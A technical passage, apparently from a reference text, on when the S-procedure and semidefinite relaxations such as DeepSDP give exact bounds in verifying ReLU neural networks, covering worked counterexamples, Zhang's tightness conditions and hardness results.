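To show that this set is lossless, we write a solution of the relaxation as a sum of rank-one terms and put their states and rates into the columns of two matrices X₁ and Y₁. If the columns of X₁ are linearly independent, the two conditions give Y₁ = iX₁K for a Hermitian matrix K whose eigenvalues lie between −ϖ and ϖ. We combine the original terms using the entries of each of K's orthonormal eigenvectors as coefficients. The new terms have the same sum, and each satisfies y = iωx for one eigenvalue ω. The remaining cases follow from Meinsma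 and colleagues' lemma for repeated real scalars, which applies because ω/ϖ is a real number between −1 and 1 that multiplies every state.

The generalised S-procedure now gives the generalised Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma. The form h is positive on the whole frequency range if and only if some Hermitian P and positive semidefinite Q satisfy

h(x, u) + y*Qy − ϖ²x*Qx + x*Py + y*Px > 0 for every nonzero (x, u).

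If the range includes all frequencies, Q drops out and we get the strict form of the ordinary lemma.

For example, let y = −x + u. At frequency ω, |x|² = |u|²/(1 + ω²), which is at least |u|²/2 when |ω| ≤ 1. To prove that |x|² > c|u|² on this range for a given c < 1/2, we take h = |x|² − c|u|² and substitute u = x + y. With P = c and Q = q, the sum becomes

(1 − c − q)|x|² + (q − c)|y|².

This is positive whenever c < q < 1 − c, and such a q exists exactly when c < 1/2. Without Q, the coefficient of |y|² would be −c, and no choice of P could make the expression positive. This is expected because |x| tends to zero at high frequencies.

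### Admitting every valid multiplier

Carsten Scherer's full-block S-procedure, from 1997, is exact for any number of blocks. Szabó, Biró and Bokor, in *Multivariate S-procedure*, state a common version for a closed, bounded set of uncertainties. For our loop, it says that I − MΔ is invertible for every Δ in the set if and only if there is a Hermitian form P(w, v) with two properties:

- P(w, Mw) < 0 for every nonzero w.
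- P(Δv, v) > 0 for every nonzero v and every Δ in the set.

If such a form exists, no nonzero pair (w, v) can satisfy both v = Mw and w = Δv. Conversely, if I − MΔ is always invertible, we can write down a suitable P at once:

P(w, v) = |v − Mw|² − ε(|w|² + |v|²).

When v = Mw, the first term vanishes, which leaves a negative value. When w = Δv, the first term equals |(I − MΔ)v|², which is at least a fixed positive multiple of |v|² because the set is closed and bounded, so a small enough ε works.

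This proof assumes nothing about the blocks, not even that the set of uncertainties is convex. But to check the second property for this P, we must already know that I − MΔ is bounded away from singularity for every Δ in the set, which is the original question. In the example with one real and two complex numbers, one valid P covers all Δ of norm at most 0.9, while the (D,G)-scalings cover only norms below 1/√3, about 0.58.

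Scalings use only forms such as Σ dⱼ(|vⱼ|² − |wⱼ|²), which are nonnegative for every allowed Δ by construction. General multipliers have no such guarantee, so nonnegativity must be imposed as a separate matrix inequality for each of infinitely many Δ. Szabó notes in *S-procedure* that engineers usually relax these to a finite number of inequalities.

When the set of uncertainties is the convex hull of finitely many matrices, one way to do so is to require that P(w, 0) ≤ 0 for every w. Then P(Δv, v) is a concave function of Δ, and it is enough to check the corners. For m real parameters that each lie in an interval, there are 2ᵐ corners, so the number of checks grows exponentially with m. The restriction can also make the test inexact, because it may exclude every valid multiplier. For instance, the explicit P above satisfies it only if |Mw|² ≤ ε|w|² for every w.

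## Do the constraints of a ReLU network meet any of these conditions?

The constraints of a general ReLU network meet none of the conditions in the previous sections, and the S-procedure can be lossy even for a single neuron. Finsler's lemma covers the linear equations between layers, but not the neurons. The sign condition does hold in the special case of upper bounds for networks with nonnegative weights and biases and suitable input limits, but a much simpler method gives the same bound there.

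A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result x. In a ReLU network this function is z = max(0, x). The neuron is active if x > 0 and inactive otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's values, plus a constant.

The verification question is whether the output stays at or below a number d for all inputs within given limits. For example, in image classification, the inputs are pixel values that may each change slightly, and the output is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If this difference stays below zero, no allowed change gives that wrong class a higher score than the right one.

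### A network as a list of quadratic constraints

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced z = max(0, x) with three constraints:

z(z − x) = 0, z ≥ x, z ≥ 0.

The equation makes z equal to 0 or x, and the inequalities leave only the larger of the two. An input u with α ≤ u ≤ β satisfies (u − α)(u − β) ≤ 0. The sums x are linear functions of the previous layer, so we can substitute them into the other constraints.

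One neuron with one input therefore has four constraints, one for the input limits and three for the neuron. A network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons has 14 constraints. Two are for the input limits, four are products and eight are linear inequalities. After the substitution, only six variables remain.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) apply the S-procedure to such a list in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. Their method, DeepSDP, sets f = d − output, so valid multipliers prove that the output never exceeds d. The matrix condition is linear in d, so a semidefinite solver can search for the multipliers and the smallest provable d together.

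DeepSDP also uses a constraint for each pair of neurons,

(zᵢ − zⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≤ 0,

which holds because the line between any two points on the graph of ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. In the network with four neurons this adds six constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues found that pairs within one layer did not improve the bounds, but pairs across layers did. They also compute rough limits on each x beforehand. If these show that a neuron is always active, then z ≥ x becomes the equation z = x, and its multiplier can have either sign.

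They tested DeepSDP on random networks with ten inputs and one output, where each input was within 0.2 of 1. The table gives average upper bounds on the output over 100 networks of each depth. An integer programming solver found the exact maximum for networks with one and two hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
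| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

DeepSDP's average bound is about 5 per cent too high with one hidden layer and 24 per cent with two. The exact solver's average time rose from 0.04 seconds with one layer to 26 seconds with two, and DeepSDP's rose from 0.8 to 8 seconds. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) point out in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, which is not always exact.

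### A loss with one neuron

Let z = max(0, x) with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1. The largest possible output is 1, but the best bound from multipliers is 25/24. The multipliers 2/3 and 1/6 prove it:

25/24 − z + (2/3)z(z − x) + (1/6)(x + 4)(x − 1) = (2/3)(z − x/2 − 3/4)².

No multipliers can give an upper bound on z below 25/24, because the relaxation allows a weighted average of two points (x, z) in which z averages 25/24. The points are (3/2, 3/2), with weight 25/36, and (−3/2, 0), with weight 11/36. Both lie on the graph of ReLU. The first violates x ≤ 1, but the second lies strictly inside the input limits, and with these weights (x + 4)(x − 1) averages zero.

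These constraints have no Slater point, even if we require only the inequalities to hold strictly. If z > 0 and z > x, then z(z − x) is positive, which violates the equation z(z − x) = 0. But the missing Slater point does not cause the loss, because the multipliers already reach the value of the relaxation.

In this example we can remove the loss by adding a constraint. Since the output z lies between 0 and 1, it satisfies z(z − 1) ≤ 0, and the identity 1 − z + z(z − 1) = (1 − z)² proves the exact bound. But we need to know the limits on z first, and if we compute them layer by layer in a deeper network, they are usually too wide, because we treat the neurons in each layer as if they could reach their limits independently.

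### Several products at once

The S-procedure is lossless for a single equation z(z − x) = 0. The product takes both signs and is not linear, so Xia and colleagues' theorem on equalities gives a multiplier for every quadratic f that is nonnegative wherever the equation holds. With two such equations, the S-procedure can be lossy, as the following example shows.

For two neurons, let pᵢ = zᵢ and qᵢ = zᵢ − xᵢ. For ReLU these are max(0, xᵢ) and max(0, −xᵢ), so both are nonnegative and pᵢqᵢ = 0. Now take

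f = p₁² + q₁² + p₂² + q₂² + 2p₁p₂ + 2q₁p₂ + 2q₁q₂ − 2p₁q₂.

At least one of p₁ and q₁ is zero, and so is at least one of p₂ and q₂. f therefore reduces to (p₁ + p₂)², (q₁ + p₂)², (q₁ + q₂)² or (p₁ − q₂)², so it is never negative.

No choice of multipliers proves this. At the vectors (p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂) = (1, 1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 1), f equals −1. The product p₁q₁ is 1 at the first vector and −1 at the second, and p₂q₂ is zero at both. If we add any multiples of these products to f, the values at the two vectors therefore total −2, so at least one of them is negative. The linear inequalities do not help, because their terms cancel when we also add the values at the negatives of both vectors. DeepSDP's constraint for the pair, here (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) ≤ 0, does not help either, because its left side is 2 at the first vector and −2 at the second.

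We can prove that f ≥ 0 by multiplying the linear inequalities in pairs. The products p₁p₂, q₁p₂ and q₁q₂ are nonnegative, and subtracting twice each product from f leaves (p₁ − q₂)² + q₁² + p₂².

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe every valid constraint of this kind in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*. Once we fix which of n neurons are active, a quadratic form in their inputs and outputs becomes a quadratic form in the absolute values |xᵢ|. The constraint is valid for ReLU exactly when this form is copositive, meaning nonnegative for all nonnegative values of its variables, for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of active neurons. Only ReLU and its mirror image −max(0, −x) satisfy all the valid constraints. The mirror image satisfies them because its input-output pairs are the negatives of ReLU's, and a quadratic form has the same value at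 a vector and its negative.

With this complete set of constraints, the S-procedure is lossless for any form f in the inputs and outputs of a single layer, because f is in the set if the statement is true. The hard part is then checking which constraints are valid, as with Scherer's full-block multipliers. The number of patterns doubles with each neuron, and testing even one matrix for copositivity is coNP-complete. With at most four neurons, a matrix is copositive exactly when it is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries, which a solver can check. With five or more neurons, some copositive matrices cannot be written this way.

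### Polyak's theorem and increments

Polyak's theorem covers three linearly independent matrices. If d is not zero, a single neuron with input limits already has five after homogenisation: one each for f, the input limits, z(z − x), z ≥ x and z ≥ 0.

We can reduce this number by comparing two runs of the same network. Let Δu, Δx and Δz be the differences between the two runs in the network's inputs, the neurons' inputs and their outputs. The biases cancel, and the slope of ReLU gives

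Δz(Δz − Δx) ≤ 0

for each neuron. Engineers use these constraints to bound the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L|Δu|. If two neurons have output weights c₁ and c₂, the function to prove nonnegative is

f = L²|Δu|² − (c₁Δz₁ + c₂Δz₂)².

This and the two constraints give three quadratic forms without linear terms, and a Slater point exists if each neuron can receive a nonzero Δx. But both constraint forms are zero whenever Δz₁ = Δz₂ = 0, for instance when both neurons are inactive in both runs, so no combination of the two constraint matrices alone can be positive definite.

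A combination that includes f can be positive definite, but then its coefficients already give us the multipliers. Suppose μ₀f + μ₁g₁ + μ₂g₂ is positive definite, where g₁ and g₂ are the constraint forms. Setting Δz = 0 shows that μ₀ > 0. Setting Δu = 0 leaves μ₁Δz₁² + μ₂Δz₂² − μ₀(c₁Δz₁ + c₂Δz₂)², which is positive only if μ₁ and μ₂ are positive. Dividing by μ₀ gives valid multipliers, so we don't need Polyak's theorem to show that they exist.

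The S-procedure can in fact be lossy here. Let the two neurons have the weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), and let the output be z₁ + z₂. The constraints allow Δzᵢ = δᵢΔxᵢ with any slope δᵢ between 0 and 1. The change in output is then (δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂)·Δu, and since

|δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂|² = δ₁² + δ₂² − δ₁δ₂ ≤ 1,

the constraints imply that L = 1 is enough. The best that multipliers can prove is L² = 9/8, or L of about 1.06. With both multipliers equal to 3,

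(9/8)|Δu|² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² + 3g₁ + 3g₂ = (9/8)|Δu − (4/3)(Δz₁w₁ + Δz₂w₂)|².

No smaller L works, which we can show using the three vectors with Δz equal to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and Δu = (4/3)(Δz₁w₁ + Δz₂w₂). The values of each constraint at these vectors add up to zero, and those of f add up to (16/3)L² − 6, which is negative if L² < 9/8.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues measured a similar gap in a network with three neurons in two layers. The increment constraints gave L = 1.2528, while the complete set of constraints on increments gave 1.1817. The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is exact to four decimal places. Part of the gap may come from the increment constraints themselves, because they hold for every function with slopes between 0 and 1, not just for ReLU.

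The theorem on structured uncertainty gives the same limit. Each slope δᵢ counts as two toward a maximum of three, and the bound on the output counts as one, so the theorem covers only one neuron.

### Complex variables and matrix structure

For increments through two neurons, the S-procedure is lossless over complex vectors, but ReLU slopes are real. In the last example, δ₁ = (3 + i√3)/4 and δ₂ = (3 − i√3)/4 satisfy the complex versions of the constraints and give |δ₁w₁ + δ₂w₂|² = 9/8. The bound from multipliers is exact for the complex problem, and the whole gap in the real problem comes from allowing complex slopes. With more neurons, the number of constraints also exceeds the limits for the complex case.

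Diagonal structure disappears as soon as a neuron combines two inputs. Without a bias, its product constraint is

z(z − w·u) = (z − w·u/2)² − (w·u)²/4,

and the last square contains the term −w₁w₂u₁u₂/2. The quadratic parts of the input limits are u₁² and u₂². Any change of variables that keeps these two diagonal must keep u₁ and u₂ as coordinates, up to scaling, so it cannot remove the mixed term.

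The equation z(z − x) = 0 is not convex either. It becomes linear if we know whether the neuron is active. If we know this for every neuron, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The remaining problem is then a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes for networks whose only activation function is the identity.

Arima, Kim and Kojima's condition fails because the constraints cross. For example, the point x = 1, z = 0 satisfies z ≥ 0 with equality but violates z ≥ x. Polyak's theorem on small balls doesn't apply either, because it allows at most as many functions as variables. A network with n₀ inputs and N neurons has n₀ + N variables, but f and the constraints add up to 1 + n₀ + 3N functions.

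### Recurrent networks and feedback loops

A recurrent network feeds some of its values back into itself at the next time step, and a network that controls a machine forms a similar loop through the machine. If such a loop runs forever, we can sum each quadratic constraint over all time steps. The delay argument also works in discrete time, so the theorem of Megretski and Treil applies to any finite number of these sums if some signal satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Multipliers then exist for every statement that holds for all finite-energy signals satisfying the summed constraints.

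That is a larger class than the signals a ReLU network can produce. For example, the signal (p₁, q₁, p₂, q₂) that equals (1, 1, −1, 0) at one step, (1, −1, 0, 1) at the next and zero afterwards meets the requirement that p₁q₁ and p₂q₂ each sum to zero over time. The earlier form f is nonnegative at every step for ReLU, but it sums to −2 over this signal, so the theorem does not guarantee that multipliers exist for f.

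*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) also notes that the constrained system only "covers" the behaviours of the original loop, so the original loop may be stable even if no multipliers prove it.

The linear inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x are not quadratic forms, so they can enter the sums only through products such as zᵢzⱼ ≥ 0. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) derives constraints of this type. Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared sets of constraints on a loop with four neurons, where a factor α scales the effect of the neurons on the rest of the loop. They could prove stability for α below 0.699 with the products z(z − x) = 0 and products of the linear inequalities, and up to about 1.10 with the complete set of constraints.

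The theorem does not cover a single pass through an ordinary network. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the layers of a network to the time steps of a dynamical system, since the same activation function acts at each step. But the weights differ from layer to layer, so delaying a signal would change the constraints. The number of layers is also finite, so a signal cannot be delayed for arbitrarily many steps.

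### Networks with nonnegative weights

The sign condition fails for the full list of constraints, because an equation counts as two inequalities with opposite signs. The off-diagonal entry that links a neuron to one of its inputs is then positive in one of them. For some networks, however, one of the two inequalities is enough. (The derivation that follows is this reference's own and does not come from a published source.)

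Suppose that all weights and biases are nonnegative, including the output weights, and that each input lies between limits αⱼ < βⱼ whose midpoint is not negative. We want the smallest upper bound d on the output. From each neuron we keep only

z(z − x) ≤ 0,

where x is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias. The off-diagonal entries of this constraint are minus one half of each weight and of the bias. The input limits contribute −(αⱼ + βⱼ)/2, and f = d − output contributes minus one half of each output weight. None of these is positive, so Kim and Kojima's theorem says that the relaxation of the shortened list is exact.

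The shortened list of constraints also gives the same maximum as the network. The inequality puts z between 0 and x, so z is at most max(0, x). Since no weight is negative, lowering one neuron's value never raises a later neuron's value. The maximum is therefore the network's output when every input is at its upper limit, for any number of layers. This gives the exact upper bound for any output that increases with the last layer's values.

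We can also write down the multipliers. Let Zᵢ be the value of neuron i when all inputs are at their upper limits, and let rᵢ be the rate at which the output then grows with that value. The multiplier for neuron i is rᵢ/Zᵢ. A neuron with Zᵢ = 0 is never active, so we can remove it. The multiplier for input j is the rate at which the output grows with that input, divided by βⱼ − αⱼ. With these multipliers, the matrix of the weighted sum has no positive off-diagonal entries, and multiplying it by the vector of the constant 1, the upper limits and the values Zᵢ gives zero. Because all entries of that vector are positive, these two properties make the symmetric matrix positive semidefinite.

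For example, let −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, z₁ = max(0, u) and z₂ = max(0, 2z₁ + 1), with z₂ as the output. At u = 1 the values are Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 3. The multipliers are 2 for the first neuron, 1/3 for the second and 1 for the input, and they prove that z₂ ≤ 3:

3 − z₂ + (1/3)z₂(z₂ − 2z₁ − 1) + 2z₁(z₁ − u) + (u² − 1) = 2(z₂/3 − 1)² + (z₂/3 − z₁)² + (z₁ − u)².

But we can find this bound without semidefinite programming, by setting every input to its upper limit and evaluating the network once.

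Without the condition on the midpoints, the bound can be too high, although the condition is stricter than necessary. The earlier neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 has a positive weight and no bias, but its input midpoint is −3/2 and its bound is too high. In the graph of signs, x, z and the extra variable τ form a cycle with one positive edge. If we keep the upper limit at 1 and vary the lower limit, the bound is exact when the lower limit is at least −3 and too high when it is below −3.

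The midpoints and the signs of the biases do not matter for the least output. Minimising an output with nonnegative weights requires only the constraints z ≥ x, z ≥ 0 and the input limits. These are all convex, so Farkas's theorem gives multipliers. The minimum is again easy to find without multipliers, by setting every input to its lower limit.

### Why no efficient method can be lossless for every network

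Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. This holds for every input set that contains a small ball. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or an unlimited number of layers.

Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have whole-number weights wᵢⱼ, some of them negative. It is NP-complete to decide whether we can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one input per vertex and the output

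φ(u) = Σ wᵢⱼ|uᵢ − uⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges. Each absolute value takes two neurons, since |s| = max(0, s) + max(0, −s). If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, φ is the total weight between the groups.

Now let every input lie between 0 and 1. Each threshold t in that range divides the inputs into two groups, those above t and those below it, and φ(u) is the average, over all t, of the total weight between the two groups. The maximum of φ is therefore the largest total weight of any division, or 0 if no division has a positive weight. Since the weights are whole numbers, the maximum is either 0 or at least 1.

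Suppose some S-procedure were lossless for every ReLU network and used a list of constraints that we could write down efficiently. A semidefinite solver could then compute the maximum of φ to within 1/4, which is enough to tell 0 from 1. This would solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, which is impossible unless P = NP. The argument applies to any list that we can write down efficiently, including DeepSDP's, but not to the complete set of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, which requires exponentially many tests.

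Approximate answers can also be hard to find. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, with at most four neurons per layer. Even when the number of repetitions is bounded, verifying these networks with a margin for error and approximating their largest output are both NP-hard.

Exact methods exist, but they must handle the many possible patterns of active neurons. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, once we guess the right pattern, a linear program can confirm that an unsafe input exists. The search for unsafe inputs is therefore in NP. Its sequel, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), notes that the original proofs of NP-completeness were flawed, although the result is correct. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness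 of ReLU Neural Networks* that we can divide the input set into finitely many parts on which a linear relaxation has no error. Even finding the best division into two parts is NP-hard.

Verification is easier with few inputs, because the planes where neurons switch on or off divide a low-dimensional space into relatively few regions. Enumerating the regions for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of width n takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) time, which is polynomial in n when d and ℓ are fixed. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this running time is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

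## When is a semidefinite certificate for a ReLU network exact anyway?

A semidefinite bound on a ReLU network can be exact even when the constraints meet none of the general conditions for losslessness. This happens often with one hidden layer and rarely with several. Exactness depends on the weights, the input and the property being verified, and we can sometimes confirm it afterwards from the solver's output. We can close any remaining gap completely, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

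### Numbers that become vectors

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so we can assign a vector to each input and neuron, and a unit vector e to the constant 1. The entry for the product xz is then the inner product of the vectors for x and z, and the entry for x alone is the component of its vector along e. If every vector is a multiple of e, each reduces to a number, the matrix has rank one, and the solution gives an actual input. Zhang checks whether the vectors in the solution are collinear with e.

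For a neuron with input vector x and output vector z, the constraints become

e·z ≥ 0, e·z ≥ e·x, z·z ≤ z·x.

The third constraint puts z in a ball that has the origin and x at opposite ends of a diameter, and the other two leave only a cap of that ball. If x is a multiple of e, then z must be one too. When x = se with s ≥ 0, the constraints give |z|² ≤ s(e·z) ≤ (e·z)², so z is no longer than its component along e, which is possible only if z is a multiple of e. When s < 0, they give z = 0. It is therefore enough to check that the vectors for the network's inputs are multiples of e.

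Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if its only solution has rank one. If there were two different rank-one solutions, their average would be a solution of higher rank. Interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest rank, so they would find neither rank-one solution.

### One neuron

How little must we change a number a so that the neuron's output comes within ρ of a target c? In other words, we want the x nearest to a with |max(0, x) − c| ≤ ρ. Zhang proved that the relaxation is tight if and only if

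ρ ≥ |c| or ρ < c/(1 − min(0, a/c)).

If c is positive and a ≥ 0, one of the two conditions always holds. If a is negative, the second condition becomes ρ < c²/(c + |a|). The certificate is therefore inexact only if the neuron starts inactive, the target requires it to become active, and the radius ρ lies in a band below c.

To prove this, we first fix x and find the point of its cap nearest to ce. If ce lies above the cap, the distance is |ce − x/2| − |x|/2. The requirement that it be at most ρ is then

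|2ce − x| − |x| ≤ 2ρ.

For ρ < c, the boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola with foci at the origin and 2ce, and its vertex is (c − ρ)e. Solving the relaxation means finding the point of the region nearest to ae. If that point is the vertex, it is a multiple of e and the bound is exact. If ae lies too far behind the vertex, points on the sides of the hyperbola are nearer than the vertex. Zhang finds the nearest point with the S-lemma, which applies because the problem has one quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint.

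Take a = −1, c = 1 and ρ = 0.6. The nearest valid x is 0.4, at distance 1.4. The second condition would require ρ < 0.5, so the relaxation is not tight. If s is the component of x along e and t the component at right angles to it, the hyperbola is

(s − 1)²/0.36 − t²/0.64 = 1.

On this curve t² = (16/9)(s − 1)² − 0.64, so the squared distance (s + 1)² + t² from −e is least at s = 0.28. There t² = 0.2816, and the squared distance is 1.6384 + 0.2816 = 1.92. The relaxation thus gives a distance of about 1.386. For ordinary numbers x and z, the multipliers 6 and 3 prove the same bound:

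(x + 1)² − 1.92 + 6z(z − x) + 3((z − 1)² − 0.36) = (x − 3z + 1)².

The gap is small here but grows with the radius. For ρ between 0.5 and 1, the true distance is 2 − ρ, and the same calculation gives √(3(1 − ρ²)) for the relaxation. At ρ = 0.9 these are 1.1 and 0.75. As ρ approaches 1, the true distance approaches 1 but the bound approaches 0. At ρ = 1 an output of zero counts as reaching the target, so the true distance jumps to 0, and the relaxation anticipates this jump by falling gradually. (At ρ = 0.5 the vertex is still the nearest point, so the bound is exact there too, although the strict inequality in the theorem excludes this case.)

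### One layer

For a layer with weight matrix W, the question is which input x nearest to a brings ReLU(Wx) within distance ρ of a target vector c. Zhang proved that the relaxation is tight if ρ ≥ |ReLU(Wa) − c|, in which case the input needs no change, or if both

ρ < c_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wa − c‖∞ < c_min²/(2ρκ).

Here c_min is the smallest entry of c, and ‖Wa − c‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of Wa − c. The number κ is ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W and ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of the inverse. We can absorb biases by shifting a and x, so they need no separate treatment.

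These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof has to place x in several hyperbolic regions at once, and the S-procedure can be lossy there. For a single neuron with a = −1 and c = 1, κ is 1 and the conditions guarantee exactness for ρ < 1/4, while the true threshold is 1/2. They also require WWᵀ to be invertible, which is impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs.

The theorem shows when we can find the nearest input that produces a chosen output, but it doesn't cover the usual robustness test, which looks for the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead of the right one. The target in that test is a half-space of outputs, which is the limit of balls whose radius ρ and distance from the origin grow together. We can therefore approximate the test by taking ρ very large, but then the second pair of conditions always fails, because they require c_min > 2ρ and c_min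 is at most |c|, which is close to ρ.

### Why a second layer causes losses

Zhang explains the effect of depth with a network that applies ReLU to a number twice in a row. The second neuron doesn't change the output, because ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), but it weakens the relaxation. With one neuron, the output vector z must lie in the ball |z − ce| ≤ ρ. With two, the first neuron's vector z only has to satisfy the hyperbolic condition |2ce − z| − |z| ≤ 2ρ.

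For negative a and a given z, the nearest x is at distance |z| + |a| cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and e. Turning z away from e shrinks the second term, but z must lengthen to stay in the allowed region. Because z lengthens more slowly along the hyperbola than along the ball, turning it starts to reduce the total distance sooner.

With a = −1, c = 1 and ρ = 0.6 again, the minimum is at cos θ = 0.2 and |z| = 0.8, which gives a bound of 1. The bound with one neuron was 1.386, and the true distance is 1.4 in both cases. For a target of 1 and a negative a, the one-neuron bound is exact for radii up to 1/(1 + |a|), but the two-neuron bound is exact only for radii up to (1 − |a|)/(1 + |a|). If a ≤ −1, the two-neuron bound is too low for every radius between 0 and 1.

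Zhang concludes from this geometry that the relaxation is usually loose for networks with several layers. The argument explains the looseness but is not a theorem about all deep networks. The relaxation is still exact at any depth if the original input already meets the target, and so are the upper bounds in the previous section for networks with nonnegative weights.

Zhang tested networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. One network had three layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. A larger network took the full 28 × 28 images and had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. For the first layer of each network, the first two layers, and so on, Zhang solved 1,000 instances over a range of radii. Each instance started from one image and used the network's output for another image as the target. Zhang counted a solution as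 rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

For the convolutional network, the success rate was 100 per cent with one layer and 0 per cent with two or more. For one layer, the relaxation was most likely to fail at intermediate radii, as the theorem suggests. The theorem does not cover these results, because both networks have more first-layer neurons than inputs (50 neurons for 49 pixels in the smaller one), so WWᵀ is not invertible.

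The zero for deeper layers is somewhat uncertain. The convolutional problems were too large for a standard solver, so Zhang restricted each vector to two dimensions and searched for a local optimum. If the search ends with all input vectors collinear with e, the solution is globally optimal. But the search can also stop at a worse local optimum even when the relaxation is tight. Zhang found that the search consistently succeeded on tight problems but had no guarantee that it would.

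In another experiment, Zhang used large balls to approximate the usual question about misclassification, for a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The bound was exact for radii from 0.07 to 0.4 and above 60, and loose between 0.4 and 60. Even where it was loose, the input taken from the relaxation caused the misclassification, although it missed the ball.

### Bounds on the output

DeepSDP instead bounds the output over a given set of inputs. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma and colleagues adapted the collinearity method to this problem. Their first theorem is that DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron if the neuron's input, including the bias, ranges over an interval with a nonnegative midpoint.

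The vector picture gives a sharper condition: the upper bound is exact when m ≥ −r/2, where m is the midpoint and r the half-width of the neuron's input range. The highest point of the ball with diameter x has height (e·x + |x|)/2 along e. For a number x, (x + |x|)/2 is max(0, x), so the relaxation replaces an absolute value by the length of a vector. The vector x can be anywhere within distance r of m·e, and maximizing the height over these vectors gives the condition. For smaller m, the bound is r²/(4|m|), which is always too high. The neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 in the previous section has m = −3/2 and r = 5/2, which gives its bound of 25/24. The same rule holds for a single neuron with several inputs in a box or a ball, if m and r are the midpoint and half-width of the range of its weighted sum.

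Azuma and colleagues prove exactness for a whole layer with a box of inputs if the weight matrix is the identity, and in their abstract they extend this to diagonal matrices. Each neuron then has its own input, so the problem splits into separate one-neuron problems. The proof also needs m ≥ 0 for each neuron, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

They also state that DeepSDP is always exact for one layer if the inputs fill a ball or an ellipsoid, whatever the weights. This is false. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 is already a counterexample. An even simpler one has −2 ≤ x ≤ 0. The output is then always zero, but the best bound is 1/4:

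1/4 − z + z(z − x) + (1/4)x(x + 2) = (z − (x + 1)/2)².

The relaxation reaches 1/4 by putting weight 1/4 on the point x = z = 1 and weight 3/4 on the point x = −1, z = 0. The average of x(x + 2) is then zero, so the interval constraint holds on average even though the first point lies outside the interval. The published proof writes the input vectors as combinations of the neurons' vectors. It then changes the neurons' vectors but keeps the coefficients fixed, even though the coefficients depend on those vectors. The claim also conflicts with the hardness result of Froese and colleagues, which covers one layer with a ball of inputs, unless P = NP.

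| | Zhang | Azuma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What we know | One input and a target for the output | A set of allowed inputs |
| What we want | The smallest change that reaches the target | The largest or smallest output |
| One neuron | Exact condition on input, target and radius | Sufficient condition on the midpoint |
| One layer | Sufficient condition, with WWᵀ invertible | Valid for a box and diagonal weights |
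| Meaning of "tight" | One solution only, of rank one | Some solution of rank one |

In both problems, a single neuron causes losses only when it is inactive at the starting input or the midpoint of the interval. Neither set of results establishes when DeepSDP is exact for a layer whose neurons share inputs. Azuma and colleagues leave out DeepSDP's extra constraints on pairs of neurons, but adding these constraints can only improve a bound, so any case that is exact without them stays exact.

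### Checking the answer

Even if no theorem covers a network, we can test whether a particular bound is exact after computing it. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks with one hidden layer. It defines the local Lipschitz constant as the largest distance the output can move when the input moves by at most ε from a given point. The S-procedure gives an upper bound L on this constant, and the solver also returns an optimal matrix H for the relaxation.

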